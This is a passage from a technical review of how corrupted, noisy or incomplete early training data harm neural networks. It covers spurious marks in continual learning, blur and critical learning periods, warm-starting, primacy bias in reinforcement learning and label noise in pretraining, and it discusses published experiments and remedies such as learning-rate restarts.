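Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value after training on the old task. F_i estimates how important the weight was for the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each weight that pulls it back toward its old value and is stiffer for more important weights.

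F_i comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much small changes in a weight would alter the network's output probabilities. Its value depends on which images it is averaged over. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five ways to calculate it, all using training data from the old task. On a five-task version of CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 84.9% with an exact calculation, 83.3% with a common approximation, and 69.5% without EWC. But if most of the old images carry a mark, an exact calculation will only measure more accurately which weights matter for marked images.

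In the worked example, with squared error as the loss, F_i is the average square of input i. Training on marked threes gives F = (1, 0.64), and training on clean threes gives (1, 0). EWC therefore treats the mark's weight as 64% as important as the real feature's weight, although that weight contributes nothing to recognising clean threes. Lesort (2022) warns of this problem in *Continual Feature Selection*. If later data pushed the network to stop relying on a spurious feature, the penalty would resist the correction.

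EWC does not have OWM's loophole in this example, though. The real feature's weight has an importance of 1 whether the threes were marked or clean, so EWC resists changes to it equally in both runs. The clean three is still at greater risk in the corrupted run because its score starts lower. If later learning reduces the weight by 0.2 in both runs, the clean score falls from 1 to 0.8 in the control run and from 0.610 to 0.410 in the corrupted one. A thin margin can therefore lead to delayed damage even when corruption has not weakened the real feature's protection.

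Guo and colleagues did not test EWC. Pawlak and colleagues did, but their control run forgot so much that the change in the gap is only weak evidence for or against this prediction.

Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) give more direct evidence that continual-learning methods preserve spurious features in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on pairs of tasks. In one set of experiments, half of the classes in the first task appeared mostly in colour and the other half mostly in greyscale, while the second task had no such imbalance. After the second task, they counted how often a correct answer became wrong when they changed only whether the image was in colour. The more strongly a method favoured old knowledge over new learning, the more of the colour bias it carried into the second task. These measurements concern the second task, so they do not show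 that the network lost the real features of the first.

Störk concludes that a method should use held-out examples to decide what to protect, because using training examples can lead it to protect memorised noise as if it were knowledge. However, held-out images with the same mark would not solve the problem.

### Why similar classes do more damage

The explanation also requires later tasks to interfere with the real feature more than with the mark. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) suggest why this might happen in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. In their simplified model, each feature is a direction in the activity of a network's layer. If a feature is absent from a new task, training on that task does not move its direction. Forgetting is worst when old and new tasks share a feature but need it to count towards different answers.

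Masip and colleagues did not study corrupted data, but their model fits the digit experiment well. Fives and eights have no mark, so learning them should leave the network's response to the mark largely unchanged. But the network must now count their curves, which resemble parts of a three, towards a different digit. On this account, learning them would damage the real feature more than the mark even if the network used no protection. Weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks weights, is an exception because it can make unused features fade.

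In this model, a network can easily reverse some losses but not others. If a feature's direction has only rotated, later layers may no longer read it correctly, but retraining them can restore performance. If the direction has moved closer to that of another feature, the layer represents the two less distinctly. Two features of equal strength with a cosine similarity of c each keep a share 1 / (1 + c²) of their maximum capacity, which is 100% when the directions are perpendicular and 80% when c is 0.5. Later layers cannot recover the lost capacity. It is not known which kind of loss affected the threes.

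Overlap also matters in other recent theoretical work. Störk shows that when two tasks use the same feature direction but require different outputs from it, no single set of shared weights can fit both perfectly. In one simulation, ordinary training raised the loss on the old task by 13.94. A method that protected the old task kept its loss near zero, but left the same 13.94 as error on the new task. With corrupted data, the protected task consists mostly of marked images, so some of the unavoidable error can fall on clean images without appearing in either the marked threes or the new digit.

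*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) adds that strongly represented features are less vulnerable to overlap. If the network learns the strokes less firmly because of the mark, they should be easier to damage.

Theory gives less guidance on how similar two tasks must be to do the most harm. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) summarise earlier studies, some of which found that forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity, while another found that it grew as the tasks became more closely aligned. They derive upper limits on forgetting that can only rise as the best weights for two tasks move further apart, and they acknowledge that such limits cannot capture a peak at intermediate similarity. A researcher could not have used any of these results to predict that fives would do more damage to threes than nines.

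### How well the explanation fits the experiments

The timing of the losses is the most specific evidence. Fives and eights caused the largest drops in the version that used the fast gradient sign method. To see whether these digits resembled unaltered threes, Guo and colleagues trained a separate small network to distinguish unaltered threes from altered ones, then passed other digits through it and plotted its two outputs. Fives and eights overlapped with unaltered threes more than digits such as sevens did.

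This fits their conjecture, but the plots show a different network from the one that forgot. The test also used only the version with the fast gradient sign method, so its result may not apply to the corner mark. Fives and eights were also the most damaging digits in the control run, so their resemblance to threes predicts where ordinary forgetting occurs, with or without corruption.

The size of the losses is more informative. The corrupted run lost about six times as much accuracy as the control run after learning each of fours, fives and eights, as expected if corruption had reduced the margin and so magnified ordinary forgetting. Sixes do not fit this pattern, because the corrupted run lost 9 points after learning them and the control run lost none.

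The results for parameter isolation and joint training also fit this explanation. With CN-DPM, later tasks could not overwrite the expert that had learned the corrupted class. In joint training, the unmarked threes forced the network to learn to tell clean threes from fives and eights. Pawlak and colleagues blurred every image of a class, so their network had no clean images of that class to correct it. But almost any explanation based on interference from later learning would predict that parameter isolation works. These comparisons cannot show whether the protection method failed to protect the real feature or the network had learned it too weakly from the start.

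Guo and colleagues also tried a remedy based on their conjecture. They gave the network an eleventh output for images that are not digits, and trained it on about 240,000 images of random noise before it saw any digits. They repeated the OWM experiment with the corner mark. With the extra class, the corrupted run lost 14% of its initial accuracy on unmarked threes, down from 44% without it and close to the 13% lost in the corresponding control run. The final gap between the two runs shrank from 37.4 points to 1.1. A small drawback was that the control run ended 3 points lower than it had without the extra class.

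The researchers reasoned that the extra class would reduce the part of the network's feature space that belongs to no task, but the early results suggest that the network may simply have relied less on the mark. Right after learning threes, the corrupted run scored 99.35% on unmarked threes and the control run scored 99.36%, so the initial gap of 6.7 points had disappeared as well. Images of random noise have grey and white pixels in the corner, so a grey pixel there no longer identified a three. If this explanation is right, the result supports the claim that reliance on the mark leads to the later damage, but it is little evidence of how later tasks overwrite the strokes. The noise may also have made OWM restrict later weight changes more tightly, which might explain the lower accuracy in the control run.

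The rejection result and the timing of the losses both come from one digit and one method, and Guo and colleagues call the remedy a preliminary attempt. If their explanation is right, the network should still recognise marked threes much better than unmarked ones at the end of the sequence, but their reported results do not test this. If the network failed on both, the mark would not be what kept the old answers in place.

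### Did later learning destroy anything?

Lesort describes how accuracy can fall even when a network has lost nothing it learned. During a task, a network may learn features that distinguish the classes it has seen so far but fail when new ones arrive. Lesort calls these local spurious features. For example, if the only cars available are red and the only bicycles are white, a network may learn to tell them apart by colour, which would fail on a later task with white cars. Unlike the grey mark, such a feature can arise from sound data, simply because the network does not see all the data at once.

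To test this idea, Lesort designed an experiment in which forgetting was impossible. It used networks already trained on other images, with all their weights frozen except those in a new final layer. Lesort split each of four image collections into five tasks, gave each task its own outputs in that layer, and froze those outputs when the task ended. Lesort then tested the same weights twice, once with only the classes from the image's own task as possible answers and once with all the classes.

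Accuracy was considerably lower when all the classes competed. Choosing among more classes is harder, so Lesort compared the result with that of a simpler classifier, which picks the class whose average features are nearest to the input's. Its accuracy fell much less. A further check showed that differences in the overall size of the outputs did not explain the drop either. Lesort concluded that the final layer relied on features that worked only within each task. This conclusion rests on ruling out other explanations, and the simpler classifier may lose less accuracy with more classes for other reasons. But forgetting cannot explain the result, because no old weights had changed.

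The same thing could have happened with the digits. When the network learned threes, it had seen only zeros, ones and twos, and the strokes that separate a three from those digits need not separate it from a five. This would affect the control run too, so subtracting one run from the other removes part of the effect. But the mark made it even less necessary for the corrupted run to learn strokes that are unique to threes. Learning fives might then have exposed the weakness of the learned features without destroying any of them.

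Here too, retesting the final network with only the digits zero to three as options would help distinguish between the two possibilities. The same ambiguity arises with language models. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites work in which a different prompt restored abilities that a model seemed to have lost.

Later learning can also repair damage. Lesort added small coloured squares to CIFAR-10 images so that the colour predicted the class, and changed the colours with each task. After one task, a network was almost perfect on images with the squares and close to chance on images without them. As the colours changed over ten tasks, the networks sometimes learned a good solution that did not depend on the squares, although they often lost it again. A method that strongly preserved the first task's features would have made this recovery less likely.

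## Can corrupted data also harm the tasks learned afterwards?

In the experiments with a faint mark, only the marked class was harmed, but heavier corruption can also harm later tasks. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred the images of one task in a sequence, the network sometimes also ended up worse at later tasks, whose images were all sharp. The size of this effect depended on which classes they blurred and which continual-learning method they used. Other researchers have corrupted the data at the very start of training and found lasting harm, although in some of these experiments a simple change to the training procedure removes most of it.

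### Blurring one task in a sequence

Pawlak and colleagues mainly used CIFAR-100, divided into a first task of 50 classes and five more of ten classes each, and corrupted the fourth task. They built a similar sequence from Tiny ImageNet, with 100 classes in the first task and 20 in each of the others, and a shorter one from CIFAR-10, with five tasks of two classes each and the corruption in the third. They stored no examples from earlier tasks. To limit forgetting, they used either EWC or learning without forgetting (LwF), which penalises the network for changing how it scores new images on the old classes.

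They blurred the images in either all of the task's classes or half of them. Blurring half the classes alters fewer images, but it lets the network separate the blurred classes from the others by sharpness alone, without learning what the pictures show.

The table shows the difference in final accuracy on clean images between the corrupted and control runs, in percentage points. A negative number means the corrupted run scored lower. Joint training has no order, so its rows use the same class groups as the sequence.

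| Images | Training | Classes blurred | Earlier tasks | Corrupted task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LwF | All | −13.3 | −16.2 | −1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LwF | Half | −7.1 | −17.4 | −7.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | All | +1.2 | −10.3 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | Half | +0.4 | −13.5 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LwF | All | −3.2 | −10.3 | +1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LwF | Half | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 |
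| CIFAR-10 | Joint | All | +0.7 | −93.5 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Joint | Half | +0.4 | −47.4 | +0.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LwF | All | −10.5 | −24.0 | −7.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LwF | Half | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.9 |

Two of the figures for earlier tasks, −13.3 and +1.2, were calculated backwards from the overall averages. The researchers averaged five runs but give no measure of spread for these results, so a difference of one or two points could be due to chance.

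With LwF on CIFAR-100, later tasks lost 7.4 points when half of the ten classes were blurry and only 1.1 when all ten were. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that learning a shortcut impairs later learning more than a uniform change in the images does. On Tiny ImageNet, however, blurring every class harmed later tasks more than blurring half of them.

Another variation on CIFAR-100 supports the shortcut explanation. The researchers distorted every class but divided five kinds of distortion among the classes, so the network could again use a shortcut: the kind of distortion indicated which group of classes an image came from. Later tasks lost 3.6 points instead of 1.1. But on Tiny ImageNet, the same change reduced the drop from 7.3 points to 1.3.

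In joint training, the other classes lost no accuracy, presumably because the network saw sharp images of them throughout. A memory of 2,000 stored images gave similar protection. With simple replay, accuracy on later tasks changed by no more than half a point on either CIFAR collection. The images stored before the corrupted task had to be clean, however, and the corrupted classes themselves were not protected. When the researchers blurred all the training images of those classes, the network ended with 0.0% accuracy on sharp images of them. It had probably learned to treat blur as a sign of those classes, since the stored images of the other classes were sharp.

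### Did the network lose its ability to learn?

Pawlak and colleagues describe the harm to later tasks as a loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. Their figures do not establish a loss of plasticity, because the tests were run at the end of the sequence, when the network has to choose among all the classes. In the CIFAR-100 sequence, two tasks followed the corrupted one. The researchers tested the network on the second of these as soon as it had learned it, so forgetting cannot explain a low score on that task, but confusion with older classes can.

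A CIFAR-10 experiment provides some evidence of such confusion. Only one of a task's two classes was blurry, and at the end the network almost never predicted that class. It predicted the sharp class far too often, which lowered accuracy on other classes. A network with this bias could score badly on a later task even if it had learned that task's features well. Testing the network on each later task as soon as it had learned that task, with only that task's classes as options, would measure plasticity better.

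The EWC results are also evidence against a general loss of plasticity. EWC's control run had only 17.8% accuracy on earlier tasks, which left little to lose, but it reached 57.2% on later tasks, and corruption barely changed accuracy on those. Yet when every class was blurry, the gap on the corrupted task right after learning it was more than twice as large with EWC as with LwF, so the immediate harm to that task was a poor predictor of what happened later.

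The difference may arise because LwF preserves old answers, including the tendency to assign sharp images to the classes that were sharp in the corrupted task. EWC forgot much more, and may have lost that tendency too. But if this were the main cause, a stronger LwF penalty should have made later tasks worse. Instead, with half of the classes blurry on CIFAR-100, the loss on later tasks fell from 12.6 points to 7.4 as the penalty strength increased from 1 to 10, while the loss on earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1.

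Pawlak and colleagues attribute the smaller loss on later tasks to the stronger penalty, which limits how much the corrupted images can change the network. At the extreme, a network with frozen weights would be immune to corruption but would also learn nothing. The loss on earlier tasks may be larger partly because a stronger penalty preserves more of what the network learned in the control run, so there is more for corruption to erase.

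### Why the faint mark spared the other classes

Guo and colleagues found almost no harm outside the marked class, and several differences in design could explain this. Their mark covered only a few pixels, whereas blur removes fine detail from the whole image. A network trained on blurred images therefore has to rely on coarser features and is likely to change weights that other tasks also use.

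Guo and colleagues also taught one class per task, so their network never had to distinguish two classes within the corrupted task, and the mark could not serve as a shortcut. Pawlak and colleagues used sequences in which each task had at least two classes, and half of those classes could be blurry while the others stayed sharp.

The two studies also altered different shares of the images. Guo and colleagues left 10% of the images in the class unmarked in their main MNIST experiment. Pawlak and colleagues blurred every image in the chosen classes in their main experiments, and found much less harm when they blurred only 80%. A small proportion of clean images may therefore protect the other tasks, even when it does not protect the corrupted class.

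The methods also differed, and OWM's strict limits on weight changes may have helped protect the earlier digits. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. But the two sets of results are compatible, since slight corruption can severely damage one class without affecting the rest, while heavy corruption can also damage other tasks.

### Corruption at the start of training

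Pawlak and colleagues also corrupted each of the five tasks in the CIFAR-10 sequence in turn. Corrupting the first task harmed later training by far the most. This agrees with older evidence that early data can have a lasting influence on a network.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked in neural networks for an effect known from biology. A kitten deprived of sight in one eye early in life can have permanently poor vision in that eye, while the same deprivation later does little harm. They trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 images and then switched to sharp ones. They made the blur by shrinking each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. After the switch, every network trained for another 160 epochs (passes through the training data).

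A short period of blur did little harm, but if it lasted beyond about 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of the control run. The researchers then fixed the blurred period at 40 epochs and varied when it started. Blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, during rapid early learning, and had little or no effect when it began much later.

The kind of corruption also mattered. Neither turning the images upside down nor consistently swapping the class names caused lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did less damage than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest this is because a network learns nothing about natural images from noise, but learns from blurred images that natural images have no fine detail.

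The effect also occurred in a fully connected network on MNIST and in ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. It was larger in deeper networks. The experiments did not establish, in general, exactly when the sensitive period ends. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes this gap and proposes a way to identify the period during training.

#### A possible sign inside the network

To see how the network was changing, Achille and colleagues measured how sensitive its predictions were to small weight changes. They used the Fisher information, as EWC does, and added it up over all the weights:

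tr(F) = E_x E_y ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖².

Here p_w(y|x) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to label y for image x. The average is over the training images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions.

In a network trained on sharp images, this quantity rose quickly and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving. Its rise and fall closely followed the network's sensitivity to blur. In a network trained first on blurred images, it grew and stayed substantially higher than in the sharp-image network, even after the images became sharp.

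A network trained on sharp images also relied mostly on its middle layers, whereas one trained on blurred images for 100 epochs relied more on its upper layers. Switching the second network to sharp images hardly changed this, but a network could partly reorganise itself if the blur ended earlier.

These measurements could in principle have revealed a difference before the network saw any sharp images. But they had to be compared with a control run, and the researchers did not test whether a particular value could predict how well a damaged network would recover. The figures for lasting damage come from accuracy at the end of training.

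#### Is early blur always harmful?

In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) argue that early blur can be useful if it fades gradually. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with strong blur for 13 epochs, milder blur for 27, and mostly sharp images for the remaining 160. They still blurred about a fifth of the images in that last stage to preserve the network's ability to handle blur.

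With ResNet-18, the error on sharp images rose from 5.2% to 6.9%, but the average error on images with 15 other kinds of distortion fell from 25.0% to 18.8%. The error on undistorted images rose more with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a collection of larger photographs, going from 11.0% to 16.0% in a single run.

Most of the robustness seems to come from training on some blurred images, and the timing may matter little. When Raj and colleagues blurred a fifth of the images throughout training, the error was 6.2% on sharp images and 18.0% on distorted ones, compared with 6.6% and 17.6% under their gradual schedule.

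They also tried 20 epochs of strong blur followed abruptly by 180 epochs of sharp images, and the final error on sharp images was 20.2%. They attribute this to the network forgetting the blurred images, but it is not obvious why forgetting them should harm its performance on sharp ones. The error is also much higher than Achille and colleagues' results would suggest for such a short period of blur. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) offers some support for the broader idea that gradual changes do less harm, and criticises earlier studies of plasticity for assuming abrupt ones.

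### Restarting the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each weight change. Developers often reduce it during training so that the network settles on a solution, but this also makes it harder to recover from bad early data. With this in mind, Pawlak (2025) repeated the main ResNet-18 experiment of Achille and colleagues in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*.

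Pawlak used heavily pixelated images, and again followed them with 160 epochs of clean ones. The learning rate started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% after every epoch. After t epochs it was therefore

0.1 × 0.97^t.

A network trained on corrupted images for 60 epochs would start training on clean ones with a learning rate of about 0.016. After 100 epochs, the learning rate would be about 0.005, one-twentieth of its original value.

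With this schedule, Pawlak reproduced the lasting drop in accuracy, even compared with a control network trained for the same total number of epochs. But the gap almost closed when Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 when switching to clean images. Higher restart rates generally improved recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs widened the gap, because the rate would have been higher without a restart.

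Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, and concluded that the shrinking rate could not explain it. But their constant rate on CIFAR-10 was only 0.001. Both results are consistent with the idea that a network needs large enough weight changes to move away from what it learned early on. The damage was lasting under particular training settings, but not irreversible in general.

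A restart may be less useful in continual learning. In these experiments the network only had to relearn the same classes from better images, so overwriting what it had learned from the corrupted ones did no harm. In a sequence of different tasks, larger weight changes could also erase what the network had learned from earlier, uncorrupted data.

Pawlak compared several common corruptions at moderate strength, without a restart. Early training on images with altered brightness or colour saturation caused no measurable loss. Gaussian blur, fog and snow caused losses of less than two percentage points, while pixelation, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise caused larger ones. The ranking changed with severity, and at the highest level tested, noise did less harm than blur or pixelation.

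#### Damage confined to a few classes

In other runs, Pawlak corrupted only some of the ten classes during the early stage. The network then often mistook images of clean classes for corrupted ones. When half of the classes had been corrupted, it mistook images from each half for classes in the other, but did not show this extra confusion among the classes that had always been clean. As in the sequence with half-blurred tasks, the network had apparently learned to use the corruption to tell groups of classes apart.

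This damage is easier to miss because average accuracy can remain high when only a few classes are affected. Pawlak also concludes that restarting the learning rate repairs it less well, but the evidence for that is limited. The paper shows which classes the network confused, but does not report how much accuracy a restart recovered in these runs.

### When the early data are sound but incomplete

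A network can learn less well even if nothing is wrong with its early data. Developers often receive data in batches and continue training the existing model instead of starting again, a practice called warm-starting. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained one network on a random half of an image dataset until it had learned those images, and then on the whole dataset. They trained a second network on the whole dataset from the start.

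Both networks learned the training images equally well, but the warm-started one usually did worse on new images. With ResNet-18 and Adam, a common training algorithm, the warm-started network's accuracy was 74.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.0% for the other network, and 35.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 41.4%. On SVHN, a set of house-number photos, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. Training first on half of CIFAR-10 for even a few epochs reduced the final accuracy.

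The problem did not show in training accuracy. Ash and Adams did find a sign of it in the second stage, but only after the new data had arrived: new images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones. A gradient is the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the error on an example, so the two halves of the data were influencing the weights very unevenly.

Larger learning rates could close the gap here as well, but the networks then took about as long to train as new ones, and their final weights had little in common with those from the first stage. Ash and Adams found a cheaper remedy, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new stage, they change every weight θ to

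λθ + p,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 and p is a small random number. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident but largely preserves its choices, which leaves it easier to retrain.

Pawlak repeated this experiment in the same framework used for the pixelated images. Early training on only 1,000 clean images, 2% of the dataset, did more lasting damage than any of the image distortions. Restarting the learning rate eliminated the gap. How well other remedies work depends on the network. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), penalties on large weights more than made up for the loss in most small models but gave no advantage in the larger VGG-16.

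If a network first trains on corrupted images and later does worse than a new network, some of the difference may come from warm-starting (training from already trained weights) rather than from the corruption. The network should therefore be compared with one that first trained on clean versions of the same images for the same length of time.

#### Wrong labels and the size of the network

*FIRE* (2026), a study of ways to restore plasticity, lists noisy labels and small early datasets among the reasons networks trained in stages do worse on new data. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested an extreme form of label noise by training fully connected networks on MNIST and two similar datasets, with a fixed random label for each image. This is much more disruptive than consistently swapping class names, because the network has to memorise the images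 one by one.

They then trained the networks mainly on correctly labelled images and compared their final error with that of control networks of the same size that had started with correct labels. The difference between corrupted and control runs, calculated as before but on the later task, was large in small networks and almost disappeared in wide ones. Small networks could learn the later task, since those that started with correct labels did.

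By the end, networks of every size had low accuracy on the random labels they had learned first, so the harm in small networks outlasted the behaviour the early data had taught them. But the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the early data, because one in four updates in the second stage still used randomly labelled images.

Harwani and Zheng also looked at which units in the network were most active in each stage. Small networks reused more of the same units, which could explain why they had more trouble adapting. But the researchers could calculate this overlap only after the second stage, so a developer could not have used it as an advance warning.

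### Early data in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. It collects its own training data, which change as its behaviour improves. The agent usually stores this data and trains on it many times, so its earliest data can have a large influence.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named this influence in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their most extreme experiment, an agent had to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let the agent collect only 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points, and then let it train normally. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

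An agent that behaves badly also collects poor data, so it may fail because it has nothing useful to learn from. Or it might have lost the ability to learn even from good data. To test this, the researchers took an agent that was failing because it updated its networks nine times per step, and gave all the data it had collected to a new agent with the same settings. The new agent quickly learned to perform well, so the data were good enough, but the first agent could no longer learn from them.

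To fix this, the researchers reset some or all of an agent's layers to random values at regular intervals while keeping its stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised a typical score for one common algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), from 501 to 656. They judged plasticity only by the rewards the agents earned, so they had no way to identify the problem before an agent failed to improve.

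The early data in these experiments were not corrupt. The agent merely trained on a few of them too often. In a simpler setting, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, changed the early data themselves. They first trained an image classifier on digits with some classes much more common than others, and then trained it further by rewarding correct answers. The chance of drawing the i-th most common class was proportional to

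i^(−β).

With ten classes and β = 1.2, the most common class appears about 16 times as often as the rarest. The more uneven the early data were, the longer the network took to learn the rare classes in the second stage, even when the new data concentrated on them. Prolonged training on the rare classes also made it forget some of the common ones.

Nguyen and colleagues found a possible sign of this difficulty in the network before the second stage. They calculated how closely the labels of the rare classes matched the kinds of change that small adjustments to the network's weights could produce. The match was poorer after more uneven early training. A developer could calculate this without further training, but would need labelled examples of the later task.

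### Noisy observations and a direct test of plasticity

Low rewards or accuracy can have many causes. *AltNet* (2025), a study of agents that lose plasticity, notes that the underlying cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, so it is hard to tell from a network's state whether it can still learn. A more direct test is to save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one point in training, and see how well it learns something new.

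Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, did this throughout the training of SAC agents. They tested the critic, the part of an agent that estimates future rewards. For each test, they took the critic's current predictions, added a random offset between −1 and 1 to each, and trained it for a fixed number of steps to produce the new values. If L is the error before this training and L′ the error after it, plasticity is

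(L − L′) / L.

A critic that reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8. The starting error stays nearly the same throughout the agent's training, because the targets are always offsets from the critic's current predictions. This makes early and late tests easier to compare.

The researchers trained the agents on three simulated movement tasks and added random noise to the agents' observations or actions. Plasticity fell most sharply very early in training. Noise in the observations made the drop worse on the two harder tasks. On the four-legged robot task, most of the runs that did no better than random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity.

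On the easiest task, however, noise in the observations left the critics more plastic on average, perhaps because it kept them from settling too early on a simple solution.

Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped the agents overall, and the advantage grew with the amount of noise in the observations but not in the actions. This fits the idea that noisy observations make it more important to preserve plasticity, but resets also address instability in the critic, the network that estimates future reward. In the noisiest runs with the four-legged robot, these estimates grew out of control. Bordne and Biedenkapp consider this instability a more serious cause of failure there than the gradual loss of plasticity.

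The noise continued throughout training, so the experiment cannot show whether noisy early data would harm an agent that later received clean observations. Low plasticity may have been partly a result of failing at the task, as well as a cause. The test did reveal the loss of plasticity during training. But Bordne and Biedenkapp compared each run's final score with its average plasticity over all of training, and this comparison doesn't show whether an early drop could have predicted a later failure.

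## Do large pretrained models show harm only after fine-tuning?

Developers usually build a large model in at least two stages. They first pretrain it on a very large dataset, such as text from the web, to produce a base model that has learned general patterns. They then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose, such as following instructions. These stages form a sequence of tasks like the digit sequence, with pretraining as task S and the last round of fine-tuning as task K. If some of the pretraining data are corrupt, g(S) is the gap between the corrupted and control base models, and g(K) is the gap between the same two models after fine-tuning.

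Control runs are much harder to do with large pretrained models, because the most expensive stage of development has to be repeated with clean data. Researchers have therefore used small models, compared checkpoints from a single training run, or corrupted only a short extra stage of training. So far, experiments with corrupted data have mostly found harm that already appears when the base model is tested on clean data. The best evidence that a base model can have a weakness that appears only after fine-tuning comes from models trained on uncorrupted data.

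Such a weakness would matter because of how developers choose base models. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that developers usually pick the base model with the best scores and then look for the best way to fine-tune it. This yields the best final model only if fine-tuning preserves the ranking of the base models.

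### Wrong labels in pretraining

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* (2023), Chen, Wang and colleagues pretrained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. Before training, they replaced 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels with random wrong ones. They also pretrained networks on YFCC15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, after mismatching the same proportions of images and captions. For these networks they used CLIP, a method that trains a model to match each image with its caption.

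The researchers then froze each network and trained only a new final layer on other datasets, a technique called linear probing. For 14 of these datasets, they tested the layer on the same kind of images it was trained on. Other tests involved a distribution shift, such as using a layer trained on photographs to classify sketches.

When 5 or 10% of the pretraining labels were wrong, average accuracy rose slightly on the 14 ordinary datasets but fell on the shifted images. Heavier noise lowered accuracy on the ordinary datasets too, and lowered it further on the shifted images. A developer who compared these networks only on the ordinary datasets might have preferred one pretrained with some wrong labels.

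A longer follow-up, *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), added ViT-B-16, an image model with the transformer design used in language models. The table gives the pretrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, on ImageNet's standard test images. The networks trained on captions classified these images without training on ImageNet labels.

| Wrong labels or captions | ResNet-50, labels | ViT-B-16, labels | ResNet-50, captions | ViT-B-16, captions |
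|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.96 | 78.70 | 32.64 | 45.43 |
| 5% | 79.18 | 78.13 | 30.86 | 44.10 |
| 10% | 78.61 | 77.19 | 29.54 | 43.22 |
| 20% | 76.27 | 74.67 | 27.72 | 40.48 |
| 30% | 73.11 | 68.12 | 26.53 | 38.57 |

Comparing the noisy networks with the clean one would therefore have revealed some harm before any transfer. With 5% of the labels wrong, ResNet-50 lost 0.8 points. That is about three times the standard error from testing on 50,000 images, although results would also vary somewhat between training runs.

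The harm on sketches was not delayed either. Linear probing leaves a network's features unchanged, so they were already less suited to shifted images before probing, and a harder test revealed this.

The follow-up also used two methods that change the network's internal processing. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to the network's layers, while full fine-tuning can change every weight. The more fine-tuning could change, the smaller the differences between the noisy and clean networks became, whether noise had helped or hurt. After full fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 networks performed almost alike, though a clear gap remained between the ViT-B-16 networks. Further learning therefore reduced the effects of noise, whereas delayed damage would have become more visible.

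The results were similar for four systems built on ResNet-50 that locate objects in photographs or trace their outlines. Having 5% wrong labels in pretraining raised their scores by 0.1 to 0.5 points, and having 30% lowered them by 0.6 to 1.3. All these tests measured how well the networks learned new tasks, not how much they retained from pretraining.

#### How the noise changed the features

To see what the noise had done to the networks, Chen and colleagues recorded the features that each one computed for the images in a new dataset. They arranged them in a matrix F, with one row per image and one column per feature, and applied singular value decomposition:

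F = UΣVᵀ.

This finds a set of perpendicular directions in the features and gives each a singular value, σ_i, which measures how strongly the images' features extend in that direction. Dividing each singular value by their total gives its share, p_i. The researchers used the shares to define two measures, singular value entropy (SVE) and the largest singular value ratio (LSVR):

SVE = −Σ p_i log p_i

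LSVR = −log p_1.

SVE is high when the features spread evenly over many directions. LSVR is high when the strongest direction has only a small share, which is the reverse of what its name suggests. Two invented sets of four singular values show the difference:

| Singular values | Share of the largest | SVE | LSVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 80% | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 50% | 1.22 | 0.69 |

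More noise in pretraining moved the networks from the first pattern towards the second. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network needs extra directions to memorise wrong labels. A few extra directions give the new final layer more features to use, which could explain the small benefit on ordinary datasets. With heavier noise, memorised errors take up more of the feature space. The researchers link the decline on shifted images to the weakening of the strongest directions, which earlier research had associated with features that transfer well.

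The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. SVE also kept rising as the noise increased, while accuracy on the ordinary datasets first rose and then fell. A developer therefore cannot tell from a high SVE whether the extra directions are useful.

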